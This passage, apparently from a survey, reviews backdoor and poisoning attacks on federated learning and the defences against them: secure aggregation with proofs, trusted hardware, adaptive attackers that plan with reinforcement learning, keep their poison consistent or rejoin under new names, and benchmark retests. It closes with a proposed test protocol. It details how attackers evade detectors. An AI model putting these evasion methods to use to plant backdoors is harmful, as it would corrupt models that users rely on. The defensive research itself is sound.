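Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, combine secure aggregation with such proofs. Before training, the server sets up a committee of clients, 512 in most of the measurements, who help with decryption. To add up one set of updates, the protocol then needs three exchanges of messages:

1. Each client $i$ picks a fresh secret key $s_i$ and encrypts its update $x_i$ as $y_i = As_i + e_i + \Delta x_i$. Here $A$ is a public matrix, $e_i$ is a little random noise, and $\Delta$ is a large number that keeps the update distinguishable from the noise. The client splits its key into shares, one for each committee member. It sends everything to the server with proofs that it encrypted correctly, that the shares fit together, and that both the length of $x_i$ and its largest entry are within the limits.
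2. The server drops every client whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining shares. Each committee member checks the shares it receives. If one is wrong, the member sends a complaint that the server can verify, so a malicious member cannot get an honest client excluded by lying.
3. The server announces the final list of clients. Each committee member adds up its shares from those clients and returns only the total. From these totals the server reconstructs the sum of the keys, which decrypts the sum of the updates but no single update.

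The last step works because the encryption is linear:

$$\sum_i y_i - A\sum_i s_i = \Delta\sum_i x_i + \sum_i e_i$$

Suppose each update is a single number, with $A = 7$ and $\Delta = 100$. One client has the update 3, the key 5 and noise of 1, so it sends 35 + 1 + 300 = 336. Another has the update 4, the key 2 and noise of −2, so it sends 14 − 2 + 400 = 412. The server adds these to get 748 and learns from the committee that the keys sum to 7. It subtracts 7 × 7 = 49, which leaves 699, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 7, the sum of the two updates. (The real protocol uses far larger numbers and modular arithmetic.) If the limit were 6, a client with an update of 50 could not produce a valid proof and would drop out before the server added anything.

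Ma and colleagues measured the computation on a laptop-class processor and simulated the network with 1,000 clients. A client needed 1.1 seconds for an update with about 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for one with about 16,000. The whole aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for messages. An earlier protocol that gives the same protection would have taken at least 203 seconds, because it needs 9 to 13 exchanges and slow phones delay each one.

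These models are tiny. Proof time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries, so a model with 11 million parameters would need almost three hours of computation per client per round. Ma and colleagues place very large models outside the protocol's scope. They also assume that some authority has issued each client a key. This brings back the problem of registration, because an attacker who obtains many keys can submit many updates, each within the limits.

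### Proofs for larger models, and what a limit misses

Lycklama and colleagues tested proofs on an image classifier with 273,000 parameters and 48 clients. A round took 21 seconds with ordinary secure aggregation. Proving every value was within a limit would have taken about 2,200 seconds, so they had the server check a random selection of values, chosen after the clients had committed to their updates. This reduced the time to 131 seconds, about six times as long as ordinary secure aggregation, but clients still had to send about 24 times as much data.

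The spot checks work because a malicious update usually breaks the limit in many places. If 0.5% of its values are too large, $k$ random checks miss all of them with a probability of about $0.995^k$. Around 3,700 checks bring this down to one in 100 million, whatever the size of the model. But if an attacker exceeded the limit in only five of the 273,000 parameters, the same checks would miss all five about 93% of the time. Spot checks also don't work for a limit on the update's overall length, since one enormous value can make the encrypted sum of squares overflow and look small.

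Even a perfect proof that an update is within the length limit only restores clipping, and a slow attacker whose updates are already short can provide that proof. In the same paper, a length limit of 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped a backdoor that made the model label green cars as birds, even when the attacker took part in every round. Limits were much less effective for rare targets, such as pictures of one airline's planes, which few honest clients have.

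Splitting each update between several servers reduces the resources such checks need, provided that the servers do not collude. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on talks with companies, that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. The method can also add communication. *PINE* (2023), which verifies limits on the length of updates in this setting, notes that an earlier implementation needed at least 16 times the communication.

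### Keeping the memory on the client

Worker momentum avoids some of these problems because each client stores its own running average, so the server doesn't have to identify clients. Karimireddy and colleagues note that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation. Every client can know the previous aggregate, so each can clip the difference between its own contribution and that aggregate, then submit the result for summing.

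A malicious client could again refuse to clip. In principle, a proof like Armadillo's could force it to clip, since the clipped difference is also a vector with a limit on its length. The server would then have a defence with memory without having to read updates or keep a record of clients. The defence would still need clients that take part more than once, because a phone that takes part once has a running average of one update, which is as noisy as the update itself.

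### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. If the server aggregates there, a detector can examine individual updates while the operator sees only the result. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how a client can check such a server. The operator publishes the code and its hash, a fingerprint of the code. The hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, and the client checks this statement against the published hash before sending any data. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, uses trusted hardware because joint encrypted computation would require too much computing power.

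Google's new system, which Daly and colleagues describe, goes further. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and the hardware decrypts it only for programs that Google has listed in a public log. All the training happens on the server. This is federated learning only in a loose sense, since the data leaves the phone, although Google cannot read it.

Daly and colleagues built the system for privacy and did not test it against poisoning, but its design would limit an attacker. A malicious phone could still upload false data, but it could not scale up its update or skip the clipping, because Google's program computes the update. It also could not choose which rounds to attack or adapt its trigger to the current model, because the system collects all the data before training starts. The program could also apply a client-side defence such as FL-WBC to everyone's data, so partial adoption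 would no longer be a problem.

Keeping a record would also be possible, because programs can save encrypted information between rounds. The detector's code would be public, but the operator could load its thresholds at run time and keep them secret. But the histories would be even shorter than before. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the new system reduced the most times any phone could appear from eight to three.

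Trusted hardware has known security weaknesses, and Google has so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one of the paper's examples. If someone discovered a backdoor two months later, the server could no longer retrain on the same data with the attackers' contributions removed.

### Storage and running time

A model with 11 million parameters takes up 44 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and so does each update. The server can keep one running sum for each client that has sent an update, as FoolsGold does, or store every update, as FedRecover requires.

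| Setting | One running sum per client | Every update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, 10 per round, 200 rounds | 4.4 GB | 88 GB |
| 12 banks, all in each of 200 rounds | 0.5 GB | 106 GB |
| 1 million phones, 1,000 per round, 1,000 rounds | 28 TB | 44 TB |

A consortium could fit either record on an ordinary disk. For the phones, keeping running sums saves only about a third of the space, because most phones that take part do so only once or twice.

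Detectors that store only a summary of each update need far less space. FedMAST reduces each update to 28 numbers, or 112 bytes, so the summaries of all 2,000 updates in the 100-client setting would take up less than a quarter of a megabyte. But a server can't rebuild a model from these summaries, so if it keeps nothing else, it can't use repair methods like FedRecover.

Stored updates can also leak private data if they are stolen. Google's 2019 system held individual updates only in memory and wrote nothing to disk until it had combined them. Bonawitz and colleagues present this as a protection against attacks inside the data centre, because it leaves no logs of individual updates to steal. Without those logs, however, a defender cannot trace a backdoor through old updates.

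Running time is a smaller obstacle, at least for small models. FedMAST added about 2.7 seconds per round with ten clients, increasing the total time of a 200-round experiment from 98.5 to 107.4 minutes. But the network had only 0.27 million parameters. Widening its layers to reach 11 million would multiply the computation for ordinary training by about 40, and the computation of singular values for the drift check by about 260.

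## Attackers who plan across rounds, and how defences are tested

A server that can keep a record of clients' behaviour still has to deal with attackers who know about the record. Such an attacker could behave well until it has a good record, or keep its poison the same from round to round so that its behaviour doesn't seem to change. It could also weaken its updates when the server appears to be rejecting them, or come back under a new name after the server expels it.

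Researchers have tested most of these tactics, but usually one at a time, and often with attacks that only ruin the model's accuracy. Behaving well before attacking is the least studied tactic. In Ali and colleagues' test, the check on the current round caught such attackers immediately, so the test does not cover attackers whose updates can pass that check.

### Learning an attack in simulation

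Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, had malicious clients plan with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The planning problem has three parts:

- The state is what the attacker knows at the start of a round: the current global model and how many malicious clients the server has picked.
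- The action is the update that those clients send.
- The reward is higher when the next model does well on both ordinary and triggered inputs. If the server would repair the model, the attacker calculates the reward on the repaired version.

The attackers build a simulation of the run from their own data and what they know about the server, practise in it, and then apply what they learned to the real run. With a discount factor of 0.99, an effect 100 rounds away still counts 37% as much as an immediate one, so the attackers have a reason to make the backdoor last.

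In the experiments, five of 100 clients were malicious, the server sampled ten per round, and the data were IID. About 58% of rounds therefore had no malicious client. The planned attack's success rate (ASR) still reached almost 100% within 100 rounds under Krum and the median, and stayed there. Under norm clipping, the planned attack took about 220 rounds to reach that level, while an ordinary repeated attack never got above 50%. The planned attack also survived two methods for repairing a finished model, because the attackers had included those methods in the simulation.

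Under plain averaging, the backdoor's ASR was still 80% in round 300, even though the attackers had stopped after round 100, compared with less than 40% for three other attacks.

Krum kept the attack success rate of repeated poisoning at 5.1% in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. The settings differ, but the rate was probably low partly because the attackers there did not adapt to Krum.

The planned attack depends heavily on knowing the defence. When the attackers prepared for plain averaging and the server used norm clipping, the attack failed because their updates were too aggressive. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure of the defence should plan for the worst case and keep adjusting during the run, but they leave this to future work. They also did not test any defence that keeps a history. Such a defence would make planning harder in one respect, because the attacker would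 have to guess the score stored for it, which often depends on updates it cannot see.

### Staying consistent from round to round

A client that adds the same poison in every round looks perfectly honest under FLDetector's formula. Xie, Fang and Gong confirmed this weakness in experiments, although their attack ruins the model rather than planting a backdoor. They noticed that older attacks partly undo themselves, because malicious clients push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. Their attack pushes in the same randomly chosen direction every round. If the global model has not moved that way over recent rounds, the malicious clients send weaker updates.

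The experiment added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones and sampled 10% per round. FLDetector classified every malicious client as honest on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model's error rate rose from 34% to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Testing eight defences and plain averaging on each of the five datasets gave 45 combinations, and in 29 of them the model ended at or near random guessing.

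The damage did not depend only on how many malicious updates got through. On shopping records, FLAME let through about 44% of them and Multi-Krum about 32%, but the error rate was 28% under FLAME and 74% under Multi-Krum. FLCert also failed, which is consistent with its proof, because with the ten groups used here the proof covers only four or five malicious clients, even when the vote is unanimous.

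Xie, Fang and Gong then designed a detector for this attack. It counts how often the parameters in a client's updates change direction between rounds and flags clients whose parameters do so too rarely. The detector worked until the attackers randomly varied about 8% of each update. Its accuracy then fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.

These results only partly apply to backdoors. Almost any direction will ruin a model if clients push far enough, so an attacker can pick one at random and stick to it. A backdoor needs particular changes, which may shift as the model learns. But a client that trains on the same poisoned records every round also sends fairly consistent updates, so FLDetector's weakness probably matters for backdoors too.

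### Coming back under a new name

*Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious clients that reconnect after the server expels them. Twenty clients trained a model for 50 rounds to predict diabetes from survey answers. The attackers first sent random noise. Once expelled, they reconnected immediately and switched to the stealthier "a little is enough" attack.

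The model's final accuracy was 50.5% with Krum, about what guessing would give, and 58.1% with the trimmed mean. The researchers then had the server issue each client a secret key tied to its identity, and made clients prove they held it whenever they connected. Expelled clients could no longer rejoin, and final accuracy rose to 74.0% with Krum and 74.6% with the trimmed mean.

The experiment shows how much damage reconnecting can do, but the protection depends on how hard it is for a banned attacker to get a new identity. In the prototype, the client tells the server its identity and receives a matching key. This doesn't stop an attacker from making up a new identity, and Szeląg and colleagues assume that changing one is difficult. The server must also detect a malicious client before it can ban it. The attacks in the experiment degraded the model without planting a backdoor, and a backdoor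 that never lowered accuracy might not get the client expelled.

### Servers that plan

If attackers can plan over the whole run, so can the server. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. Its state contains three measurements of every client's update: its direction, its length, and its effect on accuracy on a small validation set. It also contains the server's current belief about whether the client is malicious. The possible actions are to raise, lower or keep the client's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1 and scales the client's weight in the average. The reward is

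$$R = a_1\,\mu_P + a_2\,\tau_A - a_3\,\delta_C - a_4\,\gamma$$

Here $\mu_P$ is validation accuracy, $\tau_A$ rewards correct penalties for malicious clients, $\delta_C$ counts unnecessary penalties for honest ones, and $\gamma$ is the ASR. The weights $a_1$ to $a_4$ set the importance of each term. A real server could calculate only $\mu_P$, because it doesn't know who is malicious or what the trigger is. It would have to learn in a simulation, as the attackers in Li and colleagues' work did, and would do badly if the real attack differed from the simulated one.

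Trust changes from round to round by the rule

$$TS \leftarrow TS\,(1 - 0.3A + 0.2C)$$

where $A$ measures how anomalous the client's update is and $C$ how useful. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A blatantly poisoned update cuts full trust to 0.7, and two very useful updates bring it back to 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1. A client that poisoned every third appearance could therefore start each attack with full trust. The upper limit of 1 does help in one way, because a client cannot save up trust as it can in AGSD.

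Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five per round, one of them malicious. The ASR climbed throughout the run:

| Round | Accuracy | ASR | Detection score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 20.4% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 56.8% | 26.1% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 62.3% | 42.9% | 0.50 |

By the end, the server could not tell malicious clients from honest ones. The comparison covers only other ways of choosing actions, including random choice, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.1% and an accuracy of 16.3%. Without a test of plain averaging, it isn't clear that the defence reduced the ASR. The experiment assigns malicious clients in each round, which may have made memory less useful. A client's past behaviour is a poor predictor if it can be honest in one round and malicious in the next.

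Palit presents the method as suitable for secure aggregation, and simulates secure aggregation by removing some of the measurements. But even the most limited version uses the direction of each client's update, which secure aggregation hides.

Game theory can also model how the attacker responds to the defence. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) makes the server the leader. The server knows how likely each type of attacker is, but not which one it faces. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the settings of simple existing defences. In *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024), the server prepares against simulated attackers and then adapts during the real run.

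The 2024 paper includes a proof that the learning method gets within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change of strategy. The number of steps needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of samples per step to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 64 times as many samples in total. The proof applies only to the modelled game and does not limit the ASR in a real run. In a CIFAR-10 test in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023), 5% of clients planted a backdoor while another 10% tried to ruin the model. The defence kept accuracy high and considerably reduced the ASR.

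Wehbi and colleagues use a simpler, zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the server loses. The attacker chooses how heavily to poison. The server works out the attacker's best response, sets its sensitivity accordingly, and weights clients by reputation and by how unusual their updates look. The game leaves out the fact that both sides want the model to stay accurate, the server for its users and the attacker to avoid attention.

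### BackFed's retests

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Dao and colleagues built BackFed, with 14 attacks and 17 defences, so that others could compare them under the same conditions. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, ten of 100 clients are malicious, the server samples ten clients at random each round, and the data are moderately non-IID. The model first trains without attackers, for 2,000 rounds with plain averaging and then 300 with the defence. For the next 300 rounds, malicious clients attack whenever the server picks them, and honest training then continues for another 300.

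These results for detectors show the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the last 30 attack rounds. BackdoorIndicator teaches the global model an extra task on unrelated images, then tests each client's model on that task.

| Detector | Malicious updates caught | Flagged updates that were malicious | ASR, fixed patch | ASR, A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.2% | 96.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 60.5% |
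| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 93.5% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% | 96.9% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% | 17.2% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% | 99.6% |

The two detection columns are for the fixed patch. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the sampled clients are malicious on average, so flagging clients at random would be right about 15% of the time. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator all did worse. Multi-Krum did best, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

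FLDetector's two detection figures were the same for all five attacks. It would get these figures by flagging five clients, two of them malicious, so the attack may have had little effect on which clients it flagged.

Ozdayi and colleagues' sign rule had reduced the ASR to 0% in their own test. Against the fixed patch, the ASR averaged 11.3% under the rule, but it reached 100% at some point in the run and stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack ended. Even without an attack, a model trained from scratch with the rule was only 27.9% accurate on handwritten characters, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

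Claims about attacks also failed to hold up. The distributed attack reached an ASR of 37.8%, lower than that of an undivided patch with the same number of pixels, although its inventors had found it stronger. The inventors had all the attackers take part together at regular intervals, and when Dao and colleagues did the same, the distributed attack was again stronger. *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed attacks, focuses on separating the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers.

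Some of the differences came from coding mistakes. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had normalised the image, whereas a real attacker can only alter the original. The code for 3DFed contained an error that weakened DeepSight, one of the defences 3DFed was supposed to evade. Neurotoxin used the same data for poisoning and testing.

Dao and colleagues conclude that triggers which adapt to the model defeat every detector, but in their own results BackdoorIndicator reduced the attack success rate of A3FL, which uses such triggers, to 17.2%. However, on handwritten characters, BackdoorIndicator wrongly flagged 99.1% of updates in rounds without attackers.

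### Nine detectors on uneven data

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested nine detectors on six datasets, mostly against the distributed attack. They sampled 25 of 100 clients per round, made 30% of clients malicious and had them poison 20% of their data. They counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate was below 20% and accuracy fell by no more than 3 points.

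They split the classes among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, in which a lower $\alpha$ makes the split more uneven. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a moderate split, FLAME and FreqFed mostly worked. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the ASR was 91.9% under FLAME, 93.5% under FreqFed and 96.3% under FLDetector. On loan records divided by US state, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, only FoolsGold and the detector FL-Defender succeeded. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the mix of loan outcomes was similar from state to state, so the last layer of a client's model mainly revealed the backdoor.

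Weaker poisoning was often harder to detect. When each client had data from only two classes, FoolsGold failed with 20% of the malicious clients' data poisoned but succeeded with 40%. FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data and succeeded when they made three or more. These results support the earlier doubt about single-round detectors, whose tests mostly used heavy poisoning.

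FLDetector looks better here than in BackFed, partly because of how Ye and colleagues scored it. It needs several rounds of history before it can act, and the backdoor got in during those rounds. The attack success rate then fell too slowly to drop below 20% soon. Ye and colleagues therefore judged FLDetector by the share of malicious clients it caught, so a run counted as a success could still leave a working backdoor in the model.

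The two studies also disagree about FLAME on moderately uneven data. It is hard to say why, because they differ in the number of attackers, the sample size and the amount of poison.

Ye and colleagues conclude that filtering updates before aggregation cannot resist backdoors. This is too broad, because they studied only nine methods, not including AlignIns, MASA or FedMAST, and they recommend three of the nine when data are only mildly uneven. Their conclusion is more convincing in their most extreme test, where each honest client has examples of only one class and nobody can tell from the updates alone whether a client has labelled its data honestly. In that test, FLDetector scored malicious clients as more consistent than honest ones.

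### What most tests leave out

Tests of defences usually start with rounds that have no attackers. BackFed starts with 2,300 such rounds, and FedMAST's main tests began with a history from 50. In a consortium of banks, though, a malicious member could be present from the first round.

Tests are also short. Palit's ran for 50 rounds and FedMAST's for 200, while Google trained one keyboard model for 3,600. More rounds can change the result in either direction. In a test by Xie, Fang and Gong, an older attack did serious damage for about 1,000 rounds, and then its effects largely cancelled out.

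The biggest gap in testing is the attacker who knows what the server has stored. Li and colleagues' attackers planned ahead but faced no defence that used information from earlier rounds, and the attacker in FedMAST's adaptive test did not try to hide its drift. *Hammer and Anvil* borrows a better standard from cryptography, which is to assume the attacker has full information, because a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less. For a history-based defence, full information must include the stored scores.

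### A test protocol for the whole run

A defence that claims to protect the whole run should pass the following tests. Each would have exposed a problem described above.

1. Start the attack in round 1, with no clean history, and repeat the test with an attack that starts after the model has converged. FLDetector let the backdoor in before it had enough history to act.
2. Poison over 1,000 rounds, then continue with 300 honest ones. Report the highest ASR as well as the average, since the sign rule averaged 11.3% but reached 100%.
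3. Use four schedules: one scaled-up round, light poison in every round, poison in some rounds only, and many clients that each poison once. Krum and the trimmed mean each stopped one kind of attack and failed against another.
4. Sample clients at random and don't tell the defence how many are malicious. Multi-Krum had this information in BackFed, and random sampling produced the malicious majorities that raised the ASR in Ali and colleagues' tests.
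5. Reduce the poisoned share of the data in steps, from 50% to 1%, and report the worst result. FoolsGold stopped an attack at 40% and missed it at 20%.
6. Use a moderate split ($\alpha = 0.5$), a very uneven one ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a natural one, such as loans by state. FLAME failed on the very uneven split. Report rejections for each honest client, because FedMAST's overall rate hid a few clients that it rejected most of the time.
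7. Give the attacker the code, the thresholds and the stored scores, and let it plan over the run. A small adjustment was enough to defeat the detector that Xie, Fang and Gong had designed for their own attack.
8. Let expelled clients return under new names, and report how many names the attacker needs. Reconnecting clients reduced a model protected by Krum to guessing.
9. Repeat each test five times, and compare the defence with plain averaging and with a version that erases its memory after every round. Palit's results lack the comparison with plain averaging, and memory made little difference in STAR-FL.
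10. Add triggers to the original inputs and measure the ASR on a clean model too. One adaptive trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before anyone had poisoned the model.

The full protocol takes 60 runs for a single attack, because it combines four schedules with three data splits and repeats each combination five times. At the speed of FedMAST's experiments, each run of 1,300 rounds takes almost 12 hours, so all 60 would take around 29 days on one machine. It makes sense to begin with light poison from round 1 on the very uneven split, because a defence that fails there does not protect the whole run.
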